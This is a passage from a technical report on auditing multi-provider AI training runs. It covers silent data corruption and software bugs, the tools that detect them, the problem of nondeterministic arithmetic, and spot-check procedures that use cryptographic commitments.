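Meta synchronises its machines with a precise time protocol, but separate cloud companies may not share a time source, so records that don't depend on clocks are safer. CCL-D labels every exchange with its group and a running count kept by each chip, so two providers can both identify exchange 48,210 even if their clocks disagree. *SCOUT* also records the training step and a fingerprint of the exchange each chip requested, which would expose a chip that requested a different one.

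Replicas at different providers often go a long time between synchronisations, as in DiLoCo. This gives a fault fewer chances to spread between providers, but it can delay its detection. If a replica trains alone for 20 minutes between exchanges, it could be stuck for most of that time before any other replica has to wait for it.

Zhang and colleagues' network monitor can partly resolve disputes over whether the sender or receiver is at fault. It measures the speed of an exchange and how much data is still waiting at the sender's network card. If the speed falls and data piles up at the card, the trouble is in the network or beyond it. If nothing piles up, the sending chip had little to send, so the cause comes before the network card. In their tests, competing network traffic and an overloaded chip both slowed the exchange, but only the competing traffic made data pile up.

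To settle a dispute, an auditor would want these records from both providers' machines:

- the group, running count, type and size of each exchange;
- which chips joined it, and how much each sent and received;
- how much data was waiting at each network card;
- the temperature, clock speed and error counts of the servers involved;
- the software versions and settings on each server;
- the measured difference between the providers' clocks;
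- any later repairs and tests, and whether the fault came back.

The trainer has to save the exchange records promptly, because Meta's tool, for example, keeps them only temporarily in the servers' memory. The records are typically less than 1 MB per chip, so a snapshot of 8,000 chips would be under 8 GB, about a hundredth the size of a checkpoint for a 70-billion-parameter model. The trainer should also send the auditor a commitment to each snapshot when saving it.

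Sometimes even these records won't show whether the sender or the receiver caused the error. The auditor should then list both servers, record the cause as undetermined, and deduct the lost time without counting it against either provider.

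## Errors that raise no alarm

A stalled chip stops or slows the run, so someone eventually investigates, but a chip that returns wrong numbers at normal speed may not disrupt the run at all. When faulty hardware produces a wrong result without an error message, it is called silent data corruption. Salpekar and colleagues describe a case at Meta in which 32 consecutive weights in a 2-trillion-weight model suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers traced those weights to a server, and diagnostic tools confirmed that it was faulty.

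A silent software error looks much the same from outside, but the hardware is correctly running a program that specifies the wrong calculation. With either kind of error, the run continues, the chip-hours add up, and the log may look normal.

### Software that trains the wrong way

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collects 88 silent training errors from bug reports, forums and industrial reports. Users' code caused 32% of them, training frameworks another 32%, and hardware 12%. The collection includes only errors that somebody had noticed and explained, so it may understate the share of hardware faults, which are hard to diagnose.

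Their main example is an error in gradient scaling. Training programs often "clip" the gradient, which means shrinking it when it is too large. In 2022 Hugging Face, an AI company, trained a 176-billion-weight model called BLOOM on 384 chips. The chips in a replica held different pieces of most layers, but each had its own copy of some small ones. A bug applied clipping to those small layers on the first chip only, so the copies received different updates and drifted apart. The loss looked normal. The team noticed after ten days, while investigating something else, and needed nine more days to merge the copies and limit the damage. In those ten days, the chips had worked for

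384 × 24 × 10 = 92,160 chip-hours

Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model. Merging the mismatched copies raised the loss on held-out text by 1.1% after 2,000 steps and by 3.1% after 4,000. The loss logged during such a run is therefore that of the unmerged copies, and users receive a merged model that is slightly worse.

Whole replicas can also diverge. In one case, a user's program called the model's inner parts directly, bypassing the wrapper that averages gradients between replicas, so their weights went out of sync. Comparing the replicas' commitments to their shared weights, as in a run on several providers, would expose this.

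A third bug skipped data. The program that prepared inputs for Pixtral, a model that takes images and text, returned only the first item of each batch. With eight items in a batch, the model would train on only one of them.

Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to catch errors like these. It runs well-tested example programs and records their function calls and hashes of their weights. From these records it infers rules that hold under certain conditions, such as "these copies should be identical on every chip", and then checks new runs against them. TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 reproduced errors within one training step, while detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient norm caught only two.

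The two errors that TrainCheck missed matter to an auditor. In one, the software miscalculated the total number of steps and stopped training early. In the other, the code that saved checkpoints corrupted them. Every training step was correct in both cases, so TrainCheck had no broken rule to find. An auditor can catch the first error by comparing the final step with the specification, and has a good chance of catching the second by loading the checkpoint and checking that its loss matches the log.

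Widely used training software also contains such bugs. *TTrace* (2025) describes a checker that found all 11 silent bugs its developers had reproduced from the issue pages of two software libraries. It also found three new ones, which NVIDIA confirmed. Some of the bugs scaled a calculation's input wrongly, and others left out an exchange between chips.

### Why memory protection misses arithmetic faults

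AI chips protect their memory with error-correcting codes, but an auditor cannot rely on these to expose a faulty chip. When the chip stores a number, it adds a few check bits computed from that number. When it reads the number back, it recomputes the check bits, and a mismatch means that something changed in storage. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) explain in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that the most common codes correct one wrong bit and detect two, but cannot detect an error in the calculation itself.

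Suppose a chip multiplies 3 by 5, and a defect turns the answer from 15 (1111 in binary) into 13 (1101). The simplest error-detecting code adds one check bit to make the number of 1s even, so the chip stores 1101 with a check bit of 1. When the chip reads the number back, it counts four 1s and the check passes, because the wrong answer hasn't changed since it was stored.

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on defective chips from ByteDance's clusters. The chips' memory-error counts did not correlate with their wrong results, and their clock speeds and temperatures looked like those of healthy chips. The hardware records that help find a slow or overheated server are therefore not proof that a server calculated correctly.

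Software can check some arithmetic with checksums. If a program multiplies matrix A by matrix B to get C, the sum of A's rows, multiplied by B, should equal the sum of C's rows. This works for matrix multiplication but not for many other operations in a model. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, tried checksums on real faulty servers and found them unreliable. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that the faults lay outside the matrix-multiplication units. This is plausible because only about four of the 23 defective chips in the ByteDance sample made their first detected error in an ordinary matrix multiplication.

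### Training on machines known to be faulty

Ma and colleagues borrowed 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy server and trained the same model on both, with the same data and a fixed order of operations. Healthy servers gave identical results under these conditions, so any difference came from the fault. They compared the servers at three levels.

At the first level, they compared the outputs of individual parts of the model. After each comparison, they overwrote the faulty server's result with the correct one to stop errors from building up. Twelve of the 15 servers produced errors. The worst computed 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation incorrectly, but eight of the 12 computed fewer than one value in 100,000 incorrectly. The errors came in bursts, and some wrong values were more than 100 times too large or too small.

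At the second level, they compared the gradients from a single training step and then reset the faulty server's weights. Even on the worst server, the error never exceeded 5.1% of the true gradient's size.

At the third level, Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate. The faulty servers' loss stayed nearly identical to the healthy server's while their weights drifted steadily away from its weights. One server made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights began to drift quickly. Most of the servers drifted at similar rates, although some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that a fault mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then determines how fast the paths separate.

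A model with a single weight, w, shows how this can happen. Suppose its loss is

(w² − 1)²

which is zero at both w = 1 and w = −1. From a starting point of 0.001, training with a small learning rate moves the weight to 1. If a fault changes the starting point to −0.001, the same training moves it to −1. The fault changed the weight by only 0.002 and the final loss is zero either way, but the two final weights are as far apart as they could be.

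A model can end up with different weights without performing worse. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-weight model on several question-answering tasks. On one task, shuffling the training data differently changed 6.7% of the model's answers, while training on most of the faulty servers changed between 0% and 6.2%. But on one faulty server, the loss spiked near the end of training, and the finished model got every question in that task wrong. The same server produced ordinary results on other tasks.

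These experiments used short runs in which a single faulty server did all the training. In a large run, thousands of healthy chips would dilute its errors. The measurements also seem to have suppressed some faults, since one server rarely made errors under the detailed first-level checks but made them at every step under the lighter second-level checks. Zheng and colleagues saw the same effect on two of their defective chips. An auditor who tests a suspect machine with heavy monitoring could therefore clear it by mistake.

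### Thousands of simulated faults

Real faulty servers are scarce, and researchers can't choose where the faults occur. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) instead simulated defects in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 chip and recorded over 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then inserted patterns that the chip's own protection would miss into 7,664 complete training runs of two small language models. Each run used 16 chips, with at most one faulty.

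Between 57% and 76% of the runs ended with a model whose perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was within 1% of normal. How the other runs ended depended strongly on the number format. The table gives results for the smaller model.

| Format | Normal result | Changed result | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16-bit) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (16-bit) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
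| FP8 (8-bit) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format, even though FP8 runs crashed most often, because the ones that didn't crash stayed closest to normal. An auditor might well agree, since a crash leaves a record, unlike an error that only makes the model slightly worse.

The effect also depended on how often the fault occurred. When it affected 1% of steps or fewer, the final perplexity was indistinguishable from normal, but at 1% the weights moved steadily away from those of the fault-free run. Quality began to suffer at 5%. With a fault at every step in FP16, the median perplexity was 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but the worst 5% of runs ended above 192.

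The loss curve revealed some of the damage. Some runs had loss spikes and recovered, while others had too many spikes to recover. In a third group, the loss settled above its normal level without triggering any alarm. In a fourth, the loss looked normal throughout while the weights drifted. Models from this last group still scored lower than fault-free ones on two language tests, so a normal loss curve doesn't rule out damage to the model.

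In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied which calculations are most vulnerable by inserting brief faults into two small models at 1% of steps. They measured both the largest change in the loss and the change that remained at the end. The most lasting damage came from faults in attention's query and key calculations, which determine how much information each token draws from earlier tokens.

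Faults in the values, and in the layers that process each token separately, caused large spikes in the loss that soon faded. Faults in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end. The attention weights always add up to 1, which limits how far a wrong query can distort the output, but the model still learns from the wrong tokens. Faults in the backward pass did similar damage almost wherever they occurred.

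So the size of a loss spike is a poor guide to how much harm a fault did. Logging the comparison scores inside attention could help. These scores normally change smoothly, but when Altenbernd and colleagues inserted faults into matrix multiplications on a single chip, some faults produced scores between 3,000 and 3 × 10^20. Xia and colleagues protect the queries and keys by calculating them twice. Together with two safeguards that take less computation, this slowed training by 1.65% on one model and 6.76% on another.

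The simulations probably exaggerate the effect of a typical fault on a large run. One faulty chip in 16 is a far larger share than one in 16,000, and averaging gradients across replicas shrinks each chip's contribution. But averaging can't remove an extreme error. If one of 1,000 replicas contributes a gradient value of 10 million, the average is off by 10,000.

### What companies have found in production

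Large runs regularly encounter silent corruption. Altenbernd and colleagues cite Google's report that it disrupted training of its Gemini models every one to two weeks, and Meta's report of six incidents in 54 days of training Llama 3. These figures include only detected corruption.

Salpekar and colleagues' failure table, which covers roughly 74 days, attributes 37 interruptions to bad numerical results. All 37 came from seven of about 4,000 servers. Tracing the causes took several hours to several days because the automatic tools that handled other failures often couldn't handle these. Meta's engineers have since built a test that runs the same short training job on many servers and compares the checkpoints. A server whose checkpoint differs from the rest is suspect.

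At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective chips in detail. A quarter of the defects appeared in tests before the chips entered service, another quarter appeared within two months, and 40% appeared after about a year. The chips' manufacturer suspects that intensive use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. So a provider's certificate that a chip passed its tests on delivery is weak evidence that the chip worked correctly during a run a year later.

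Many defects also depend on the data. One chip gave wrong answers only when the input numbers fell within certain ranges. Four chips with faulty matrix multiplication gave correct results in the two 16-bit formats common in training and failed only in other formats, so a stress test that used only 16-bit numbers would have passed all four.

This helps explain why synthetic tests, which run artificial calculations, missed more than 60% of the defective chips. Standard hardware tools found 30%, a popular stress test found 20%, and a program that searches for especially revealing inputs found 37.5%. Some defects also cause errors extremely rarely. The least frequent error appeared in one of every 100 million replays of the work that had exposed the defect, so 10,000 replays would have about a 0.01% chance of catching it.

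Zheng and colleagues therefore built SDCHunter, which replays the exact work that went wrong, with the same checkpoint, data and order of operations. It works in two stages:

1. SDCHunter divides the replicas into two halves and gives both halves the same data. It compares hashes of the results that chips pass to one another. Healthy halves should match to the last bit, so a mismatch points to a suspect group of chips. The trainer removes that group and resumes the run.
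2. It replays the faulty step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, and compares every intermediate result. The first difference identifies the defective chip.

The method works only if the software always performs operations in the same order, because rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of addition. Enforcing a fixed order changed ByteDance's step time by less than 0.01%. SDCHunter has resolved 40 incidents and cut the time needed to find a defective chip from days to under an hour.

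Zheng and colleagues also report that SDCHunter detected 100% of confirmed defective chips. All the detection rates in the comparison are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the test set was the same 40 chips that SDCHunter had already found. If so, the 100% figure would overstate how well it detects defective chips in general. In tests with artificial faults, it detected 91%. It also starts only after a symptom appears, such as a crash or a loss spike, so it can't find corruption that never causes one.

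Even when there is a symptom, hardware and software errors are easy to confuse. In one of ByteDance's cases, the loss spiked soon after a checkpoint. Engineers restarted from that checkpoint and the spike came back, which suggested a bug. The next two attempts ran normally, and later ones had spikes at different steps. The irregular pattern made the engineers suspect hardware, and they took the affected servers out of service to confirm that a chip was defective.

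But software can also cause irregular errors. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance run on a thousand chips in which a bug corrupted a few numbers only when operations finished in a certain order. When the run first diverged from a correct one, their losses differed by only 0.00001. Experts spent five days on the problem without success. In another case, the sizes of two tables didn't match, which looked like a programming error. Engineers took 14 days to trace the mismatch to a single bit that a faulty chip had got wrong.

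Zhou and colleagues' tool OpGuard compares two runs bit by bit and reports the first operation where they differ. In a separate mode, it checks for corruption continuously during training. It has found 21 faulty machines this way, all of which had passed the manufacturers' health checks.

### What this means for the three claims

These errors usually leave the compute claim correct, because a wrong multiplication takes as many FLOP as a right one. BLOOM's trainers did use those 92,160 chip-hours. The main exception is skipped data. If a trainer multiplies the number of steps by a planned batch of eight items, but a bug passes on only one, 6ND will be eight times too high. Chips that ran at 40% utilisation would appear to have run at 320%, so the hardware check would expose the error at once. A bug that skipped 5% of the data would be much harder to detect. Jiang and colleagues also reproduced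 a bug that loaded the same data several times. With that bug, the token count and the FLOP would both be right, but the model would have been trained on less varied data than the client paid for.

Whether a run counts as complete depends on its specification. If the specification lists the data, steps and settings, a run with a few corrupted steps can reasonably count as complete, but a run with BLOOM's bug can't, because the software didn't apply clipping as specified. No trainer of a very large model could honestly guarantee flawless arithmetic, so rather than require it, a client would do better to specify which checks the trainer must run and which faults it must disclose.

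The origin claim can be true even if faults during the run changed the delivered weights. A mismatch between the delivered model and a repeated calculation therefore doesn't prove that the trainer swapped the model. The checkpoint bug is a more awkward case because the run produced the file, but the file doesn't contain the model that the run trained.

Silent corruption hardly matters to a regulator who only wants to know whether a run passed a compute threshold. A client who cares about quality should test the delivered file itself, because a bad merge or a damaged checkpoint would not show up in the chip-hours or the logged loss. Silent corruption matters most to an auditor who plans to recompute part of the run, because a fault too small to affect the model's quality can still make an exact match impossible.

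The auditor should ask when the trainer removed faulty servers and which checkpoints it resumed from. Suppose a loss spike at step 60,000 exposed a defective server, and the trainer went back to step 59,000. That checkpoint may be corrupted too. One server in Ma and colleagues' study produced wrong gradients throughout training without ever causing a loss spike, so a normal loss curve up to step 59,000 is not enough reason to trust the checkpoint.

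## Repeating steps during the run to catch wrong results

A trainer can look for silent errors by doing part of the work twice and comparing the results. The comparison is complicated because two healthy chips often don't give exactly the same answer to the same calculation.

### Why two honest results can differ

A chip keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

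(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000 + 4 = 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,000 + 8 = 1,010

If the chip adds the 4s to 1,000 one at a time, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000 each time, so the total stays at 1,000. If it adds the 4s together first, their sum is large enough to change the rounded total.

Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, added 10.02, about 13.1628 and 0.2 in two different orders. The two 32-bit totals were almost identical, but they rounded to different 16-bit values, 23.375 and about 23.391.

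A training step contains many long sums, and a chip splits each of them among many small processors. Chip models differ in the number of processors and the size of their fast memory, so the software splits the sums differently. A new version of a library can change the order of addition even on the same chip. The layout of the run can also change it, because chips can combine their gradients along a ring or up a tree, which add the numbers in different orders. Engineers at ByteDance once spent three days on a mismatch that came only from a different network layout.

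Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA chip, with the same software, data order and random seed. Repeated runs on the same type of chip matched exactly, but runs on different types diverged and produced different models. An auditor who saw only the final weights might have wrongly concluded that an honest trainer was lying.

### Four ways to make results comparable

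The cheapest remedy is to use identical chips and fix every setting that affects the order of operations. Zhou and colleagues list what they fix before comparing two runs with OpGuard:

- the random seeds and the order of the data;
- the method each library uses for each calculation, and its number format;
- the route by which chips combine their results;
- on a restart, the optimizer state, the position in the data and schedule, and the state of the random-number generators.

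A fixed order added less than 0.01% to ByteDance's step time, but it can slow training more with other software. A single library upgrade can also stop the results from matching. Results from two providers should match if both supply the same chip model and the trainer controls the software on both, but not if one supplies NVIDIA chips and the other Google's.

Another remedy is to write the operations so that every chip adds in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a system for settling disputes about outsourced training, does this with a library called RepOps. When a chip multiplies two matrices, each entry in the result is a sum of many products. RepOps lets the chip compute many entries at once but adds the products within each entry in a fixed order.

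This uses the chip less efficiently. Training a 1-billion-weight model took 67% longer than usual on NVIDIA's A100 and 374% longer on the smaller T4. RepOps works only in 32-bit arithmetic, because chips follow a common standard less consistently in 16-bit formats. Large runs mostly use 16 or 8 bits, which are faster, so switching to RepOps would slow them by more than these percentages suggest. RepOps also covers only programs that run on a single chip, and Arun and colleagues leave the exchanges between chips to future work.

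Srivastava and colleagues instead let the chips' results differ slightly and then remove the difference by rounding. The trainer calculates in 64 bits and rounds to 32 bits after each layer. This usually works, but two chips' results can fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If the trainer's chip gets 2.4999 and the auditor's gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too.

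The trainer records a rounding direction only when its number is far enough from the rounded value, because otherwise copying the direction could give the auditor a wrong result. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both should round to 2, but an auditor who copied the trainer's "down" would get 1.

The method gave exact matches across all three chip types. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The main difficulty is storage. For GPT-2, a small language model with 117 million weights, the log took about 20 MB per step of only 512 tokens. At that rate, a run of 1.1 trillion tokens would need about 43 million GB, and a larger model would need more per token. Nearly all of the logged data would be useless, since the auditor had to correct only about 21 of roughly 92 million values per step. Srivastava and colleagues haven't adapted the method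 to training on many chips.

A dishonest trainer could also steer the result by choosing which way to round values near a boundary. With n such values, it could choose from up to 2^n models. But these would all come from the agreed data and settings, so the trainer could not insert an arbitrary hidden behaviour this way.

The last remedy is to set a tolerance, the largest difference that a check accepts between two honest runs of the same computation. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation by measuring how much results vary between chips, and combines this with theoretical limits on rounding error. It added about 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, but this was measured when using the finished model, not training it.

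A tolerance wide enough to allow for differences between honest runs can also hide errors. When Zhou and colleagues removed their fixed settings and accepted differences of up to 0.001, they could pinpoint only 7 of 20 known bugs. Tightening the limit to 0.00001 raised this to 10. The check also has to be limited to a short stretch of training, because honest runs drift further apart with every step.

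| Method | Reported cost | Where it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings | Under 0.01% at ByteDance | Same chip model, software and layout |
| RepOps | 67% to 374% for a 1-billion-weight model | Different chips that follow the same 32-bit standard, one chip at a time |
| Recorded rounding | 20% to 40% for the trainer, plus large logs | Three NVIDIA types, on small models |
| Tolerance | About 0.3% for using a model | Different chip types, but small errors may pass |

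None of the exact methods is ready for a large run on different makers' chips. During the run, the trainer can mostly avoid comparing results across makers by repeating each calculation on the same type of chip, usually at the same provider. An auditor who has to make that comparison will probably need to accept differences within a set tolerance.

### Comparing copies that already exist

Replicas that average their gradients at every step should hold identical weights, and comparing hashes of those weights adds almost no overhead. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which this check caught several problems. One machine was returning wrong arithmetic, and the overall gradient norm had jumped to about a million. That machine had shown only subtle symptoms in earlier runs, because the numbers inside the model were smaller. Comparing hashes also exposed a checkpoint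 program that had left one replica with some optimizer settings in 64-bit while the others used 32-bit.

Matching hashes don't show that the gradients were right. If a faulty chip computes a wrong gradient and the replicas average it correctly, they all apply the same wrong update and their weights still match. The trainer has to repeat the gradient calculation to catch that error.

### Doing everything twice

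The most thorough check is to perform every operation twice and compare the results, but few trainers would accept doubling the arithmetic. *SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead by using work and time that a run would otherwise waste.

Many training runs already recompute activations to save memory. SpareTrain keeps a record of the original results and checks the recomputed ones against it. It schedules much of the remaining duplicate work for times when a chip's arithmetic units would otherwise be idle, such as while they wait for data from another chip.

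On up to 32 of NVIDIA's H200 chips, SpareTrain slowed training by 3% to 14% compared with no protection, and was 12% to 35% faster than plain duplication. These figures imply that plain duplication added less than 60% to the training time in these tests, not the 100% that Park and colleagues give as its overhead. Communication time may explain part of the gap, since doubling the arithmetic doesn't double the communication. The 3% to 14% slowdown is still impressive, but a test on 32 chips is weak evidence of how much idle time would be available on 10,000.

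Duplicate work also keeps the chips busier, so an auditor who estimated training compute from a provider's counters would get too high a figure. The second copy doesn't add to 6ND, because the model learns nothing from it.

### A spare replica

Ma and colleagues suggest, but did not build, an arrangement that needs less compute. The trainer adds one spare replica and, at each step, gives it the same data as one of the working replicas. Before the replicas average their gradients, the software compares the spare's gradient with that replica's. The spare can be paired with a different replica at the next step.

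With 64 working replicas, the spare adds about 1.6% to the number of chips. If it checks one replica per step in turn, it will find a replica that is wrong at every step within 64 steps. Occasional faults take much longer to find. If a replica is wrong at only one step in 1,000, the spare will check it during a wrong step only about once in 64,000 steps.

A mismatch doesn't show whether the spare or its partner is wrong, so the trainer needs a third calculation to find out which. In a DiLoCo run, where replicas train separately between exchanges, the spare would also have to copy its partner's current weights and optimizer state whenever it changed partners.

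### Repeating only what looks wrong

Google used a more selective method for *Gemini 2.5*. Its software monitored the run's metrics, immediately repeated any step that looked suspicious, and then compared checksums from each chip to find where the results differed. On earlier large runs, finding a faulty machine could take many hours, and the trainer then had to redo many possibly corrupt steps. The new method usually took a few minutes.

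About 0.25% of steps looked suspicious enough to repeat, and 6% of those replays revealed real hardware corruption:

0.0025 × 0.06 = 0.00015

At Google's rates, a run of 100,000 steps would have about 250 replays and 15 corrupted steps, or about one corrupted step in 6,700. The true rate of corruption was probably higher, because this method repeats a step only if the metrics look odd, and many of the faults described earlier left the metrics looking normal.

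These replays are a small part of the roughly 4.5% of Gemini 2.5's steps that were replays or rollbacks for debugging. If an auditor finds that a trainer repeated 4% of its steps, most of the repeats may be unrelated to faulty hardware.

Where the trainer checks for suspicious values also matters. Altenbernd and colleagues propose repeating a step when its gradients would cause a harmful update. If each chip checks its own gradient, the trainer can locate the fault before it spreads, but false alarms add up. If each of 10,000 chips raised one false alarm every 100,000 steps, about one step in ten would have a false alarm somewhere in the cluster. Checking the averaged gradient avoids this problem but doesn't show which chip caused the fault.

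### Checking individual operations

A system called AEGIS makes replay much cheaper by repeating single operations instead of whole steps. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describe its use on ByteDance's clusters. It works in two stages:

1. During training, quick tests look for operations that may have gone wrong, and AEGIS saves just enough data to check them.
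2. When the chip would otherwise be idle, AEGIS completes the check, either by repeating the operation or by comparing records of two calculations that the run had already made. It reports a fault only if the results differ exactly.

Some of the quick tests are checksums like those that Ma and colleagues found unreliable. Lei and colleagues argue that 16-bit rounding hides errors from these checksums. Chips usually add up the products in a matrix multiplication in 32 bits and round only the final result to 16, so AEGIS calculates its checksums before that rounding. In tests with artificial errors, checksums calculated after the rounding caught errors as reliably only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger.

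Other tests, like SpareTrain, need no extra training arithmetic because they use activations that the run already recomputes. AEGIS makes short fingerprints of the original and recomputed activations and compares them. One such comparison caught a single changed bit in a chip's memory that the error-correcting code had missed.

In 35 million chip-hours of training, AEGIS detected 18 incidents on 13 faulty chips and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. The average was one incident per 1.9 million chip-hours, or about one every eight days on 10,000 chips, which is close to Google's estimate of one every week or two for Gemini. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second as ByteDance removed faulty chips.

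AEGIS has low overhead partly because it skips some checks. Running the checksums on every matrix multiplication slowed training by about 2.4% in separate tests. Other methods found one more faulty chip, whose errors occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't cover, and there may be other faulty chips that nobody noticed.

Lei and colleagues also tested eight machines that had previously produced silent errors. AEGIS detected all eight in ten training runs on each machine, while the manufacturer's tests found two. The comparison is probably biased against the manufacturer's tests because the machines had passed offline screening before entering service.

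These faults were hard to reproduce. On one chip, only one of 50 identical small training runs went wrong. At that rate, ten test runs would have an 82% chance of missing the fault. Another chip passed every offline test after a reboot, but the fault returned a month later. An auditor should therefore not treat one successful replay, or a clean test after a restart, as proof that a machine was healthy.

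Repeating work on the same chip can also miss a fault that produces the same error every time, because the two results will match. It catches intermittent faults because the chip is unlikely to make the same mistake twice. The incidents at ByteDance were all intermittent, although a system that relies on repetition would find those more easily. Moving some replays to another chip of the same type would help.

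### Comparing two runs to find a bug

OpGuard applies the same idea to debugging. After a loss spike, for example, an engineer runs the suspect program and a trusted version from the same checkpoint, with the settings listed earlier held fixed. The tool compares fingerprints of the data entering and leaving each major operation to find where the two runs first differ.

This requires much more checking than AEGIS does. The usual debugging mode increased training time by about 25% to 45%, and checking every operation increased it by 80% to 95%. A lighter mode for finding faulty hardware added only about 1%, because it checked only some of the exchanges between chips.

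OpGuard helped diagnose 20 production failures, but the first difference it finds isn't always a fault. When engineers applied it to a new model, they typically found between two and ten harmless differences, such as those in a table's unused padding. They checked each one and added a rule to ignore it. An auditor should ask for these rules, because a rule that is too broad could hide a real error.

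Repeating a stretch of training on fewer machines can also miss the problem. One hardware failure appeared in a run on 1,024 machines but not when engineers repeated the run on 512, because the faulty machine wasn't among them. If a trainer says it repeated a stretch without finding an error, the auditor needs to know whether it used the original machines.

### What agreement proves

When two chips give the same answer, the hardware probably ran the program correctly, but it may still have been the wrong program. Repeating BLOOM's training steps on healthy chips would have reproduced its clipping bug exactly. Similarly, a data program that drops seven of every eight items will drop the same seven in the replay.

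Repeating a step with different software can expose some of these shared mistakes. Zhou and colleagues compared two training frameworks and found that the frameworks counted different tokens towards the loss. But even two independent programs will produce matching results if both train on the same wrong data.

Agreement is weaker evidence still if the trainer has a reason to lie. A trainer could leave out half the promised data, repeat every step perfectly and produce an excellent record of matching results. It could also skip the replays and write matching fingerprints into the log. **Redundancy inside one operator's control tests hardware, not honesty.**

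Renting the second copy from another provider doesn't test the trainer's honesty if the trainer still chooses the program and data for both copies. For that, somebody independent has to control the second calculation and check its inputs against the specification. Using a second provider can help settle a dispute over whose hardware is faulty, as long as the chips are comparable.

Arun and colleagues' Verde gives the client a correct result if at least one of the parties doing the training is honest. If all of them are dishonest, the client may accept a wrong one. Arun and colleagues also warn that supposedly separate parties could collude, or suffer the same fault because they rent from the same data centre. Different company names therefore don't show that the parties are independent, which depends on who controls the machines.

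### Records to request

These checks still produce useful evidence for an auditor, especially about whether an unexpected result had an honest cause. The auditor should ask for:

- the chip models, software versions, communication layout and fixed settings at each provider;
- which operations the trainer checked, how often, and when it switched checks on or off;
- every tolerance, alarm threshold and rule for ignoring differences, with the date of each change;
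- for each replay, the step number, the reason for it, the chips used both times and both fingerprints;
- the number of replays that matched as well as the number that didn't;
- what the trainer did after a mismatch, including which chip it removed and which checkpoint it resumed from;
- the provider's later test and repair records for that chip.

The trainer should include these records in the log codes it sends to the auditor each night, so that the trainer can't invent a faulty chip months later to explain a bad result. The auditor can then use the provider's records to confirm that the chip existed and left service at the right time.

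The auditor should also question a record with unusually few incidents. At ByteDance's average rate, a 90-day run on 10,000 chips would have about 11. A trainer with well-tested machines might reasonably have far fewer, but if it reports none, its checks may not have been working. The auditor can ask the trainer to deliberately introduce a small error in a test job and show that the same checks catch it.

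## Re-running a sample of the run afterwards

The auditor needs a spot-check, an independent replay of randomly chosen stretches of the finished run, because a replay the trainer controls can't test the trainer's honesty.

### The procedure

The trainer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, and the steps between two neighbouring checkpoints form a segment. A spot-check has five stages:

1. Before training, the trainer commits to the starting weights, the settings, and the data and its order.
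2. During training, the trainer commits to each checkpoint as it saves it.
3. After the last step, the trainer closes the record, and the auditor confirms receiving the commitments.
4. The auditor draws segments using a random number that did not exist when the trainer closed the record.
5. For each drawn segment, the trainer hands over the first checkpoint and the data. The auditor checks both against the commitments, runs the steps, and compares the result with the checkpoint that the trainer committed to at the end of the segment. The segment passes if the difference is within the tolerance.

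A trainer who knew the draw before closing the record could compute those segments honestly and invent the rest. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, therefore take the draw from drand, a public service that publishes new random numbers on a fixed schedule. Their design combines the first number published after the record closes with the record's own code. The code alone would not be safe, because the trainer could change a harmless detail of the record, work out the new draw, and keep trying until the draw missed every false segment. (The prototype they tested generated its random numbers locally instead.)

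To resume the run exactly, the auditor needs complete checkpoints, including the state of the random-number generator. The auditor also needs the data in the same order. Ordinary data-loading software changes the order when the number of machines changes, so an auditor with a smaller cluster would train on different batches. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.61-billion-weight model designed for outsiders to check. To avoid this problem, the model is trained on the same sequence of passages whatever the size of the cluster.

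### One code for thousands of checkpoints

The trainer could send the auditor a separate code for every checkpoint, but a Merkle tree reduces them all to one. With four checkpoints, the trainer first hashes each of them to get codes 1 to 4, and then hashes the codes in pairs:

left = hash(code 1 followed by code 2)

right = hash(code 3 followed by code 4)

root = hash(left followed by right)

The trainer submits only the root. If the auditor later draws checkpoint 3, the trainer sends that checkpoint, code 4 and the left code. The auditor hashes the checkpoint to get code 3, combines it with code 4 to get the right code, and combines that with the left code to get the root. If the trainer had changed checkpoint 3 after submitting the root, the result would not match the submitted root. The number of codes the trainer must send with the checkpoint grows slowly, from two for four checkpoints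 to ten for 1,024 and twenty for about a million.

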